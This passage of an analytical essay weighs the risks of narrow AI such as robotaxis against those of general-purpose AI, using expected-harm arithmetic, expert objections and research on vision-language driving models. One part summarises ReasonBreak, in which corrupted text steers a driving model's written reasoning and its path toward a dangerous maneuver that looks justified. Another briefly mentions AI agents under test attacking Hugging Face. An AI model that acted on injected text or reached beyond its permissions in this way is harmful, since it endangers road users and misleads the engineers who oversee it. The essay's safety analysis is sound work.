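Narrow systems are worse over one year in every row. At 1 in 100,000, general-purpose systems become worse than narrow ones somewhere between five and ten years, and at 1 in 10,000, within five years. Two people who agree about every death so far can therefore still disagree about priorities if one is planning for next year and the other for the next decade.

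The time horizon affects the ranking only because, in the model, the extreme risk grows faster than the harm from narrow systems. If both stayed constant, the ranking would be the same over any period. If deaths from narrow systems grew by half each year as fleets expanded, they would total about 22,700 over ten years, and general-purpose systems at 1 in 100,000 would no longer overtake them.

The published forecasts imply more expected harm from general systems than from narrow ones. Even if the 21.5% refers only to the smaller kind of catastrophe, equivalent to 10,000 deaths, the expected harm over five years is equivalent to 2,150 deaths, about twice that of the narrow systems. The lowest tournament forecast, a 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths, gives an expected 80,000 deaths.

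Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using these probabilities. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk, because the true risk may be zero and research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements resolved the question. But doubt alone doesn't reverse the ranking, because someone would have to be almost 99% sure that the risk was zero to bring 80,000 expected deaths below 1,000. Their stronger objection is that restricting powerful AI to a few companies might reduce an uncertain risk while increasing the concentration of power, which they consider a more realistic danger.

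The table also leaves out the deaths that AI prevents, which Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis has to subtract. Suppose narrow systems cause 200 deaths a year but prevent 500 through emergency braking, safer driving and earlier cancer diagnoses. Banning them would be a mistake, because it would result in 300 more deaths a year. The 200 deaths still deserve attention if engineers can prevent some of them without losing the benefits. The same accounting applies to general-purpose AI, which may speed up medical research and already helps defenders find security flaws.

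For someone deciding where to spend the next million dollars, total harm matters less than how much of it the money would prevent. Suppose better supervision of narrow systems prevented 20 of the 200 deaths. Work on general-purpose AI would match that by reducing the chance of the million-death event by 1 in 50,000. That reduction may be easy to achieve, but nobody could check whether it had happened, while 20 fewer deaths a year would show up in the records after several years. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts which risks would be easiest to reduce, so the survey doesn't show which kind of work would prevent more harm.

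### General-purpose models inside cars

Cummings's claim that cars and chatbots use related technology is truer now than when she made it. Waymo's driving model already includes a vision-language model, and researchers are developing vision-language-action models, which turn images and language into driving actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of this work, says these models adapt better to new situations and can explain their decisions in words. A model that has learned from text what a police roadblock is for might obey one even if its driving data included no roadblocks.

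The survey also lists unsolved problems, including handling rare situations, turning reasoning in words into smooth control of a car, and testing safety reliably. The first is a serious gap because handling rare situations was supposed to be the main reason for using a general model.

Researchers are trying different ways to catch bad driving plans. *RefineDrive* (2026) describes an earlier system, ReflectDrive, that scores points along a planned path for safety, searches near the unsafe ones for better points, and redraws the path around them. RefineDrive instead corrects the model during training, by pairing its failures with a diagnosis and a complete path that fits the scene. Checking plans during the drive can stop mistakes that remain after training, but the car may have to act before the check is finished.

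Driving models that use language also have weaknesses that older driving software did not. *ReasonBreak* (2026) examines Alpamayo, a driving model that produces written reasoning along with a path, and warns that corrupted text could affect both the reasoning and the path. An engineer who used the reasoning to check the path might then find a sensible explanation for a dangerous maneuver.

Self-driving cars are hard to classify under the usual definitions. Bengio and colleagues exclude systems specialized for one function or domain from general-purpose AI, but they include several models for robotics, navigation and biological molecules because developers can adapt them to many tasks. By this reasoning, the model in a robotaxi could be general-purpose even though the finished car is narrow.

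The distinction matters in practice if several car companies build on the same model. A flaw in it could cause failures in all their fleets, so licensing competing companies would protect a city less than it appears to. Road-safety regulators would see the crashes, but the fault would lie with a supplier they may not oversee. *Whose Risks Count?* normally links incidents only to the company that provides or operates the finished system. Including the suppliers of components such as general-purpose models did not change its results. Either few recorded failures come from such components so far, or incident reports seldom name them.

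### What would change their minds

Cummings's argument depends heavily on deaths that have already happened. Several more years of robotaxi growth with few serious injuries, and with repairs that last, would weaken it. So would deaths caused by an AI agent, because she could no longer contrast chatbots that produce nonsense with cars that kill people.

People who prioritize the risks of general-purpose AI should become less worried if agents work in important systems for years and stay within their permissions, or if careful trials find that the strongest models give novices no real help with weapons. A faulty robotaxi update that killed hundreds of people in one night would shift their concern toward narrow systems. Such an event is unlikely with a few thousand robotaxis on the road, but it would be easier to imagine with several million.

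Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that very rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks could count against their view, because it could leave regulators too little time to act. They also expect a system that follows commands too literally to fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with major ones. A system that did minor jobs well and then caused a disaster would be strong evidence against this. The attack on Hugging Face already challenges their claim that risk comes mainly from deployment, because OpenAI was still testing the agents. They could reply that an agent able to reach other people's computers is already deployed, even if its developer calls it a test.
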